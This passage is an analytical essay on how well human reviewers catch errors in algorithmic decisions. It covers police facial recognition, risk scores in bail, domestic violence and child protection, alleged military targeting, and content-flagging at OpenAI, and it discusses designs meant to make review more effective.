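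Both forces used software from the same supplier and began with the same threshold, so the gap probably has more to do with what the operators were seeing. An operator who gets hundreds of bad matches a day learns to distrust the alerts. One Welsh operator became visibly frustrated with his van's wrong alerts and trusted the system less, while colleagues elsewhere in the city made arrests that same day. During several London deployments, almost nothing happened for hours. Fussey and colleagues suggest that a rare alert relieved officers' boredom and encouraged them to act.

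The Welsh operators may have reviewed matches very well, or they may have rejected dozens of correct ones. Police do not check the identity of people they decide not to stop, so the log records wrong and correct rejections the same way.

### London's false alerts since 2024, and the stop of Shaun Thompson

The Metropolitan Police now raises far fewer false alerts, and it publishes some information about how officers responded to them. It counted ten false alerts between September 2024 and September 2025. It says officers did not stop four of the people flagged, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested nobody.

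If the four of ten false alerts that led to no contact were errors that officers spotted on the screen, human review caught 40 per cent of the false alerts. With only ten cases, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The four may also include people who disappeared into a crowd, since the force does not give a reason. High Court evidence for a partly overlapping period, January to 10 October 2025, recorded 12 false alerts, four of which led to no contact. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police cites 12 false alerts in a year and adds that trained officers review every alert before acting. Those statements could both be true even if review caught only a third of the errors.

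For a rough comparison, officers in the 2018–19 trials caught 16 of at least 30 false alerts, or at most 53 per cent, if all 16 of their rejections were correct. The numbers are too small to show whether officers have become better or worse at catching false alerts.

Shaun Thompson's case shows what can happen when reviewers do have doubts. On 23 February 2024 he was passing London Bridge station when the software matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson himself grievous bodily harm. Holgate and Farbey record that officers doubted whether he was the man on the list, but still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after looking at police records on his brother and a picture of Thompson's passport on his phone. Thompson says the stop lasted 30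 minutes, and he told the BBC that it was "intimidating" and "aggressive". The force later paid him a settlement.

The officers already had a reason to let the man go, but their doubt only led them to demand more proof from him. A reviewer's doubt protects people only if the rules say what should happen when the reviewer is unsure. An auditor could still count this case as a success, because the street check found the error and the man wasn't arrested. The force has since changed its policy, but it still generally expects officers to speak to a person after an alert.

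### Arrests in the United States

American police mostly use facial recognition after a crime, to compare a face from security camera footage with a database of mugshots or driving licence photos. The software returns a list of people who look similar, and an analyst or detective chooses among them. The officers have days or weeks to decide, so unlike the London officers, they can't say they had to act before the person got away.

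In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that, of 23 police departments whose records it had examined, 15 in 12 states had arrested people after a facial recognition match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own rules. The Post identified eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a match. Basic checks, such as looking into an alibi or comparing tattoos, would have cleared most of them. In one report, police described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

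Detectives in these cases often looked for more evidence, but what they found added little to the face match. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches. A search with a blurred still from a shop's camera had returned his photograph. The police had then put it in a line-up of six and shown it to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and she picked him. Her choice mostly repeated the face match. Software that searches millions of photographs for the closest likeness will tend to return someone who resembles the thief, and anyone who compares that photograph with five others will tend to choose it too, whether or not the person in it is guilty.

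New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a face match and an identification by the victim. That August, the New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. In another case, which came to light in 2026, Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent more than five months in jail over bank frauds in North Dakota, where she said she had never been.

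These counts don't give an error rate because nobody knows how many arrests have followed a face match in the United States. Most departments don't publish their searches, and prosecutors often don't tell the defence about them. Cases become public when the person is cleared and finds a lawyer or a reporter, so eight is a minimum. The Washington Post's finding about the 15 departments is better evidence about review than the eight arrests, because the newspaper examined how police had worked whether or not the suspect was innocent.

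### How well trained staff compare faces

Comparing two photographs of a stranger is much harder than most people think, even for people who do it for a living. In 2014 David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to decide whether a photograph showed the person standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else. Those with long experience did no better than new recruits.

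White and three colleagues followed this up in 2015 with a task closer to an American detective's. They used the software that screens Australian passport applications for fraud, which shows the reviewer a short list of the most similar faces in the database. The reviewer decides whether the applicant is among them. Participants got more than half of the decisions on adult faces wrong. Passport officers who used the system every day were no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

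This task is hard because a search of a large database returns only faces that look like the applicant, and the reviewer has to choose between them. As databases grow and algorithms improve, the wrong faces on the list will resemble the right one more closely.

Short courses in comparing faces don't seem to help. Alice Towler and colleagues (2019) tested people before and after professional courses lasting from one hour to three days and found almost no improvement. In a 2018 study led by Jonathon Phillips of the US standards institute NIST, forensic examiners were on average much more accurate than students, and combining one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements. But the examiners could take weeks and use their usual tools, whereas London's officers have seconds to decide.

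Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock (2023) tested how well ordinary people matched faces when helped by software that was more than 90 per cent accurate. People did better with its help, but never as well as the software alone. They often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs that most people find easy, and they overruled many of its correct answers. The participants weren't police officers, though the passport results give little reason to expect that ordinary officers would do much better from the images alone.

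### A risk score for domestic violence in Spain

Spanish police have used an algorithm called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the man, and the woman's circumstances. The software then rates the risk of another attack on a five-step scale from negligible to extreme. The rating determines what protection she gets, which at the lower levels may be little more than advice and an occasional phone call. Officers may raise the rating, but they are not allowed to lower it.

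The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers left the VioGén software's risk rating unchanged in about 95 per cent of cases. Officials gave the New York Times the same figure in 2024. The newspaper described the case of Lobna Hemid, whose husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in January 2022. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death. The newspaper also cited a judicial review of 98 killings of women, 55 of whom VioGén had rated at negligible or low risk.

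The 55 deaths show that the bottom ratings are not safe enough to justify leaving a woman almost unprotected. They don't show that the officers should have overridden all 55 scores. Most women in the system get one of the two lowest ratings, so many of the killings would come from that group even if the ratings were quite good. Killings are also so rare among reported cases that an officer who raised every rating that seemed doubtful would still miss many of the women who were later killed, and would spread protection more thinly.

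Officers who leave a rating unchanged might agree with it, lack the time to think about it, or not want to be held responsible for changing it. Eticas couldn't tell which, because the interior ministry did not give it access to the system and it had to rely on published data and interviews. The missing comparison is between women whose ratings officers raised and others with the same original rating. If the women with raised ratings suffered new attacks more often, the officers were adding information that the questionnaire missed.

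Spain's interior ministry introduced a revised version in 2025 that dropped the "negligible" category. The change guarantees some follow-up for women whose risk the old system would have rated negligible, even if no officer notices that the score is wrong.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The most serious allegation of nominal review concerns the Israeli army. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated how likely each resident of Gaza was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

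According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that about 90 per cent were correct. After that, the army let officers treat the software's list almost as an order. One source said he spent 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

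Checking the target's sex can catch some errors, because these groups have no women fighters and a woman's voice on the line means something has gone wrong. However, the sources said Lavender's mistakes included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone a militant had once owned. Most of the men among them would pass the check. If the sample was representative, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 people wrongly marked.

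The law of war has its own proportionality rule, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Two of the sources said that early in the war the army set a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If this is true, officers reviewed neither the target's identity, which they took from the software, nor the acceptable number of deaths, which was set in advance.

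The army denied this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected harm to civilians.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because a rule that analysts must examine each target independently can exist while officers spend 20 seconds on each one. But they directly contradict each other on what Lavender does. The six officers' account carries some weight because they described conduct that reflects badly on them and several of them agreed on the main points. But they were anonymous, and no log of their decisions is public. Logs of the time spent on each target would settle much of the question, and only the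 army could release them.

### Face matches and maps in immigration enforcement

American immigration agents now check faces in the street with a phone app, Mobile Fortify, which the news site 404 Media revealed in June 2025. An agent takes a photograph, and the app searches government databases for a name and an immigration record. In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, Illinois and Chicago said that agents had used it more than 100,000 times. Froude notes that agents have also used it to photograph protesters and observers without their permission.

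In principle, this is the best setting for human review discussed so far, because the agent can question the person face to face and look at documents. But in October 2025 the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee said ICE officials had told his staff that the agency treats a match in the app as a definitive determination of someone's status, and that an officer may disregard evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate. If that account is accurate, ICE's practice is the reverse of London's, where documents correct the match.

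The only detailed evidence about the app's accuracy in the field comes from a court case in Oregon. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that agents had scanned a detained woman twice and that the app had returned two different names, both wrong. One case can't establish an error rate, but two names for one face should make any reviewer suspect an error. The Department of Homeland Security has not published how many scans produce a match, how often agents reject a match, or how many people they have detained because of a wrong match.

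In the same litigation, an ICE officer testified about ELITE, the Palantir tool that shows agents a map of where people they might deport probably live. He explained that it displays how many such people there are in an area and how likely each is to be at the address shown. He said agents would prefer a place with many of them to a single house with a likelihood of around 10 per cent. DHS maintains that the tool's output is not a principal basis for decisions, but the officer described it as the main consideration in deciding where a team goes.

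An agent who checks a man's papers may correctly release him, but that check does not cover the choice of neighbourhood or show whether the team would have found as many people with a conventional list of addresses.

### Why the agreement rate does not settle it

Reviewers agreed with the software in about 5 per cent of cases in South Wales, 62 per cent in the London trials and 95 per cent in Spain. These rates do not show which reviewers were most independent, because the Welsh officers were reviewing very bad matches, while the Spanish officers were reviewing ratings that were probably right most of the time and that they could change in only one direction.

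As with the three invented teams that shared a 92 per cent agreement rate, we can't tell good reviewers from poor ones without knowing which cases the software got wrong, and each of these agencies discovers some errors more readily than others. Police in London learn that a match was false when they stop the person, and almost never otherwise. American police learn of a false match when the suspect can prove he was elsewhere. Spanish police learn that a woman's risk rating was too low when she reports another attack or is killed. If the Israeli officers' account is right, a targeting error would often have killed the person best able to report it.

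In these records, officials mostly caught errors that they could check against something other than the software's output, such as a passport, a fingerprint, a police record or an obvious difference of sex between two photographs. Errors got through when reviewers had only the same images or the same score, or when a second check, like the Detroit line-up, copied the first. The evidence is uneven, since it comes from two observed trials, the agencies' own counts, a handful of lawsuits and anonymous interviews, but it fits the laboratory results. Asking an agency what its staff can look at that the software has not already used is therefore more useful than asking how often they disagree with it.

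## Whether overrides improve decisions

An override can correct a software error or replace a correct decision with a wrong one, so human review is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Surveillance agencies publish almost nothing that would show whether it does. Courts and child protection services have let researchers study their decisions in much more detail, so the best evidence comes from them.

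### Outcomes that nobody sees

American judges decide soon after an arrest whether to release a defendant until trial, and many see a risk score when they do. If a judge releases a man against advice and he commits a burglary, the mistake is obvious, but if she jails him against advice, nobody learns whether he would have behaved. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome is visible only for the option the official chose.

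Customs officers, by contrast, learn what is in the bags they open but not what is in the bags they wave through.

Researchers can fill much of the gap if part of the process is random. The court can either show judges the score in randomly chosen cases or assign cases to judges at random so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

### A trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, which the researchers believe is the first of its kind. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond (release on a written promise to return).

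Clerks calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not influence the numbers. These are the results for missed court dates in the first 1,891 cases:

| | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, missed court | 218 (23.1%) | 221 (23.3%) |
| Signature bond, came to court | 487 (51.6%) | 484 (51.1%) |
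| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The table doesn't show how many of the people on cash bail would have come to court anyway. The share of all defendants who would come to court on a signature bond, h, is unknown, but it should be the same in both columns, apart from chance. The share of defendants who had to post bail unnecessarily is h minus 51.6 per cent without the score and h minus 51.1 per cent with it, so h cancels out when we subtract one from the other. Unnecessary bail was about half a percentage point higher with the score, and missed court dates were 0.2 points higher. The trial therefore found no sign that the score helped, but it could not have detected a small benefit, because with this many cases chance alone could produce a combined difference of about seven points in either direction.

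The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases without the score and 24 per cent with it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these departures were an improvement by comparing the judge with the tool acting alone. In 357 cases the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the outcome is on record. In the other 159 disagreements the judge set bail for someone the tool would have released, so the outcome of release is unknown. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had.

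Even with that uncertainty, the tool alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge on missed court dates and violent crime, mostly by demanding bail from people who would have behaved. A large language model also did worse than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim results as an illustration of their method.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

A larger study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It examined bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges release many more defendants than others.

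Angelova and colleagues estimated how the algorithm would have performed at each judge's own release rate. They compared a judge who releases 80 per cent of defendants, for example, with an algorithm that releases the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. To do this, they extrapolated from differences between judges. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, one judge releases 70 per cent, of whom 14 per cent miss court or commit a crime. For a second judge the figures are 80 and 15 per cent, and for a third they are 90 and 16. Extending this trend suggests that if the court released everyone with a low score, 17 per cent would miss court or commit a crime.

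On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by overriding it at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, but they overrode it at similar rates and for similar defendants, so nobody could have identified them from their agreement rates.

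The Wisconsin and mid-Atlantic results can be reconciled because the researchers measured different things. In Wisconsin the tool recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases and the judge set it in 25 per cent. Most defendants come back to court, so a tool that recommends bail too often makes many mistakes even if it ranks people well. Angelova and colleagues remove this effect by making the algorithm exactly as lenient as the judge. The Wisconsin judge may therefore have been better than the tool only at deciding how strict to be, and not at predicting who would misbehave. If so, the county could have gained much of the benefit by adjusting the formula, just as a higher threshold would have prevented most of the wrong stops in the London trials.

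Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws and policy documents that call for human oversight. He argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. The finding that most judges made the algorithm's decisions worse supports his argument. The 10 per cent of judges who succeeded show that the task is possible, but an agency that simply requires "a judge" or "an officer" to review the output will mostly get reviewers who make the decisions worse.

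### When prediction is only part of the job

Angelova and colleagues could evaluate overrides by misconduct alone because the law in that city lets bail judges consider nothing else. Sentencing judges also have to consider blame. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied courts in Virginia that give judges a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were often lenient with young defendants, who reoffend more but whom courts traditionally treat as less culpable.

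These overrides made prediction worse, but they were not necessarily mistakes. An officer who recognises a fine defaulter at a funeral and decides to leave him alone has not necessarily made a mistake either. If an agency counts every departure from a correct alert as an error, it will discourage the judgements about proportionality that software can't make.

### When a fault made the scores wrong

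In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. If the predicted risk that a child will be placed in care is high enough, the system marks the call for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

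After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so some families' scores were too high or too low. The error created an experiment that nobody could ethically have planned. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been for calls up to December 2017. Their data contain 11,802 reports, including some from before the launch.

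Staff investigated 66 per cent of all calls marked mandatory but only 57 per cent of those that the fault had wrongly marked. They did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15 per cent of the others, so the staff had picked out families who needed help.

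This is the most encouraging field evidence about human review, but it applies only partly to surveillance. A wrongly raised score is equivalent to a false alert, and staff still investigated more than half of the calls that the fault had wrongly marked mandatory. They succeeded instead in finding serious cases that the software had missed, which they could do because they answered every call, whatever its score. London's Engagement Officers see only alerts.

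### What useful overrides have in common

As in the police records, the useful overrides drew on information that the software lacked. The fault in Allegheny County corrupted the score, but staff could still read the correct records and had heard the caller. Angelova and colleagues tested this on judges by building a model that predicted each judge's decisions from the information the algorithm also had. The better judges outperformed the models of themselves, which suggests that information outside the algorithm's data helped them. The others did worse than their models, so the extra information seems to have confused them.

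In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Judges who did worse than the algorithm also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

Feedback probably matters too, although none of these researchers tested it directly. Judges hear when a defendant they released attacks someone, but they never find out which defendants they detained needlessly. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people, and misconduct did not detectably change. Hotline staff can find out what a visit revealed, but only for the calls they sent on.

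The evidence on review time is weaker still. De-Arteaga and her colleagues think it helped that staff had time to inspect the records and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. They could not vary either condition, so this is a plausible guess. If they are right about experience, the benefit could fade as agencies hire people who have never worked without the tool.

These results apply best to risk scores for travellers or visa applicants, which, like bail scores, are forecasts. But surveillance reviewers have fewer outcomes to learn from. About 29 per cent of the Wisconsin defendants missed court, whereas an officer looking for terrorists may never see one. An agency could still copy the Wisconsin design by showing officers the score only for even-numbered applications.

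### Blame and public pressure

Fear of blame also influences overrides, and some of the evidence comes from real courts. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail hearings in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common. She suggests that the advice reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake.

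Public scrutiny can make reviewers less likely to override a warning. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the pressure to be seen to be safe affected how often these judges overrode the algorithm without improving their decisions. An intelligence analyst who fears missing an attack is under similar pressure, but it doesn't ease after an election.

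### Overrides that treat people differently

Even if a score is fair, officials can make unfair decisions by overriding it for some people more than others. In an earlier study of Kentucky, Albright found that the gap in detention between black and white defendants widened after judges began to receive scores. Judges followed the recommendations more often in whiter counties and overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was black.

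The Wisconsin trial raised a similar concern about sex, which the score does not use. The judge set cash bail for 21 per cent of women and 26 per cent of men without the score, and for 16 per cent of women and 28 per cent of men with it, so the gap more than doubled. Imai and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because it rests on a few dozen women with cash bail. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

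Overrides can also narrow a racial gap. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied the Allegheny hotline over four years and found that following the tool alone would have produced a 20-point difference between the shares of black and white children investigated. Staff reduced it to 9 points. De-Arteaga and her colleagues studied a shorter period and found little change in racial differences after the county introduced the tool. Whether overrides widen or narrow a gap seems to depend on the officials and what they know, so an agency would have to count its overrides by group to find out.

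### The flagged account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Reviewers may also have to decide whether to report an alert to the police. OpenAI uses software to look for signs of violence in ChatGPT conversations, and employees examine what it flags. Although OpenAI is a private company, its referrals can lead police to visit someone's home.

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account belonging to a teenager in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken its rules and whether to inform the police. The company banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". In February 2026, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026),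 the account's owner, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then herself. Five of the dead were students at the local school. OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack, and then found that she had opened a second account.

Accounts differ on what the reviewers recommended. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) describes a debate among staff. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm that represents plaintiffs, summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to tell the police. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, which the company's leaders refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam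 Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. No court has ruled on this allegation. O'Leary's letter does not mention any disagreement.

If the allegation is true, the reviewers were right and their superiors overrode them. Better reviewers could not have fixed that, because the fault would lie in the rule for acting on alerts. If staff only disagreed among themselves, the case is closer to the stop of Shaun Thompson, where officers doubted the match.

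OpenAI's rule had required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention a target, a method and a time in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and she said the company would refer the same account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and periodic checks on the software's alert thresholds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April.

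The letter says that work on the new criteria began "several months ago", so OpenAI may have started to loosen the rule before the attack. A looser rule doesn't affect accounts reviewers have already closed unless someone reviews them again. The minister's office, quoted in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, says OpenAI has since reviewed past cases, but that it is too early to call the company's measures sufficient.

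The selective labels problem makes it hard to judge the old rule from this case. The public knows about this decision because people died, but it does not know how many other users harmed nobody after reviewers decided not to report them. A referral might have led the police to intervene in time, or they might have visited a teenager who had not yet committed a crime and left.

Looser criteria will also lead to more reports about innocent people. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current technology can't reliably distinguish a novelist writing about a murder from someone planning one. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* reports both his view and law professor Chinmayi Sharma's warning that biased software could disproportionately flag minority groups. People who expect to be reported to the police may stop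 talking to chatbots about their mental health.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company gave no breakdown of the figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Outsiders can't tell how many accounts staff examined to make those referrals, how many referrals managers refused, or what the police found. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that there is also no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

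## Ways of making review catch errors

The child protection staff and the better judges improved on their software because they had information it lacked. An agency can give its reviewers more information, or it can change how they work so that they make better use of what they have. Researchers have mostly tested the second approach, and the gains have been modest.

### What a reviewer needs

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of wartime work on radar, describes a reviewer with two numbers. Sensitivity (d′) is how well the reviewer tells correct alerts from wrong ones. The criterion (c) is how readily the reviewer accepts an alert of either kind. If H is the share of correct alerts the reviewer accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, then:

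d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 16 per cent becomes −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer is guessing, and a negative c means a leaning towards "yes". These reviewers are invented:

| Reviewer | Correct alerts accepted | Wrong alerts accepted | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
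| Sees two photographs, inclined to accept | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Sees two photographs, inclined to reject | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Also sees height, age and police records | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |

Telling a trusting reviewer to be more sceptical only changes c, the reviewer's threshold for rejecting an alert. The reviewer catches 34 more of every 100 wrong alerts but also rejects 34 more of every 100 correct ones. To catch more wrong alerts and reject fewer correct ones, the reviewer needs a higher d′, the ability to tell the two apart, which comes from skill at the task or from information the software lacks. Team A and Team B, the invented teams that each agreed with their software 92 per cent of the time, have d′ values of about 2.3 and 0.1.

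A reviewer's sensitivity to errors is useful only if the reviewer is free to reject the algorithm's output. Poland's employment service used a profiling algorithm from 2014 to 2019 that its advisers were formally allowed to override, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adds, from earlier work, that reviewers must also be in a fit state to do the job and want to do it properly.

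People can catch an AI's errors when they can check its advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a test on court papers in cases where the defendant has not responded. Reviewers with an AI assistant followed some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and its correct advice helped them more than its mistakes hurt them. This task was probably easier than comparing strangers' faces, because a reviewer can look for a missing document in the file.

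### Judging the case before seeing the answer

To prevent anchoring, an agency can have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's answer, then let them change their minds. Telling people to disregard the software doesn't seem to work. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, put labels such as "same" or "different" on pairs of faces, and volunteers were less accurate when the label was wrong, even though they had been told to ignore it.

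Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested the judge-first design in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Their 129 volunteers judged 78 pairs of faces, saw the answer of a simulated system that was right about 72 of them, and then gave a final answer. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, well short of the system's 92.3 per cent. The paper's results add up to 1,513 switches from a wrong answer to the system's right one, and 138 from a right answer to the system's wrong one.

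Most of that balance comes from the system's accuracy rather than from the volunteers' judgement about when to trust it. When volunteers had called their first answer a guess, they switched to the system's answer in 30 per cent of trials where it was right and 33 per cent where it was wrong. When they had been "definitely" sure, they switched in 6.7 per cent of trials in both cases. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 27 people solving visual puzzles, where each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching by about 42 per cent. Judging first therefore protects confident people from the system's influence, whether or not their confidence is justified.

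An important limitation of Hua and colleagues' design is that the faces disappeared before the system gave its answer, so volunteers could only choose between their own answer and the system's. A real reviewer should be able to go back to the evidence when the two differ.

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the software's output takes extra time on every case, including the many where they agree with it. This suits visa risk scores, which an agency can easily hide until the officer has rated the application. It is harder with live facial recognition, because an officer who receives an alert already knows the software has found a match. An agency might get round this by asking reviewers a narrower question that the software hasn't answered. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people who saw a model's two best answers to hard questions improved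 by 17 percentage points when the model was right, but did not improve significantly when it was wrong. This difference did not appear among people who answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. An officer might, for example, record the approximate age and visible marks of the person on camera before seeing the custody photograph, though nobody seems to have tested that.

Even where judging first prevents few errors, it gives an auditor the before-and-after answers needed to measure the software's influence.

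### Making the reviewer think

Judging first is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people reason about a case instead of reacting to the recommendation. Doctors use others, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75 per cent of cases.

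Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. A further group had no AI. The table gives the results for finding the right ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
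| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion by a quarter, but people with forcing still did much worse on those cases than people with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. Based on the published averages, accuracy in those cases was roughly 72 per cent without forcing and 67 per cent with it.

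Forcing may be a bad trade for an agency whose software is nearly always right. If it had the same effect on London's alerts from 2026, officers would have caught about three more of the 17 false alerts but also rejected about 140 more of the roughly 2,860 correct ones. Choosing food is very different from comparing faces, so these numbers won't carry over. But forcing makes most sense where wrong alerts are common, or where acting on one does far more harm than missing a target.

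Participants also trusted and liked the AI less in the conditions where they resisted its mistakes better, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although users thought it more helpful. Asking both questions brought no extra benefit. Because reviewers may prefer a less effective design, an agency shouldn't choose between designs by surveying them.

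### Two reviewers

If each reviewer accepts 40 of every 100 wrong alerts, requiring two reviewers to accept an alert would let through only 16, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If they make the same mistakes, 40 would still get through.

Two people who see the same output can be misled by it in the same way. Howard and colleagues' volunteers were swayed as much by a person's verdict as by a computer's. A second officer who sees both the software's match and a colleague's approval is therefore under pressure from both, even though the colleague may only have been following the software.

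Hiding the verdicts doesn't make reviewers fully independent, because people find the same faces confusing. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, had separate groups rate the same 160 pairs of photographs without help. One group's average ratings correlated with another's at about 0.9, but with the software's similarity scores at only about 0.5 for photographs of the same person, and apparently lower for photographs of different people. Averages exaggerate how far two individuals would agree, but the result suggests that a person's mistakes overlap less with a program's than with another person's. It may be better to have one person and the software judge separately, then combine their judgements by a fixed rule, than to add a second person.

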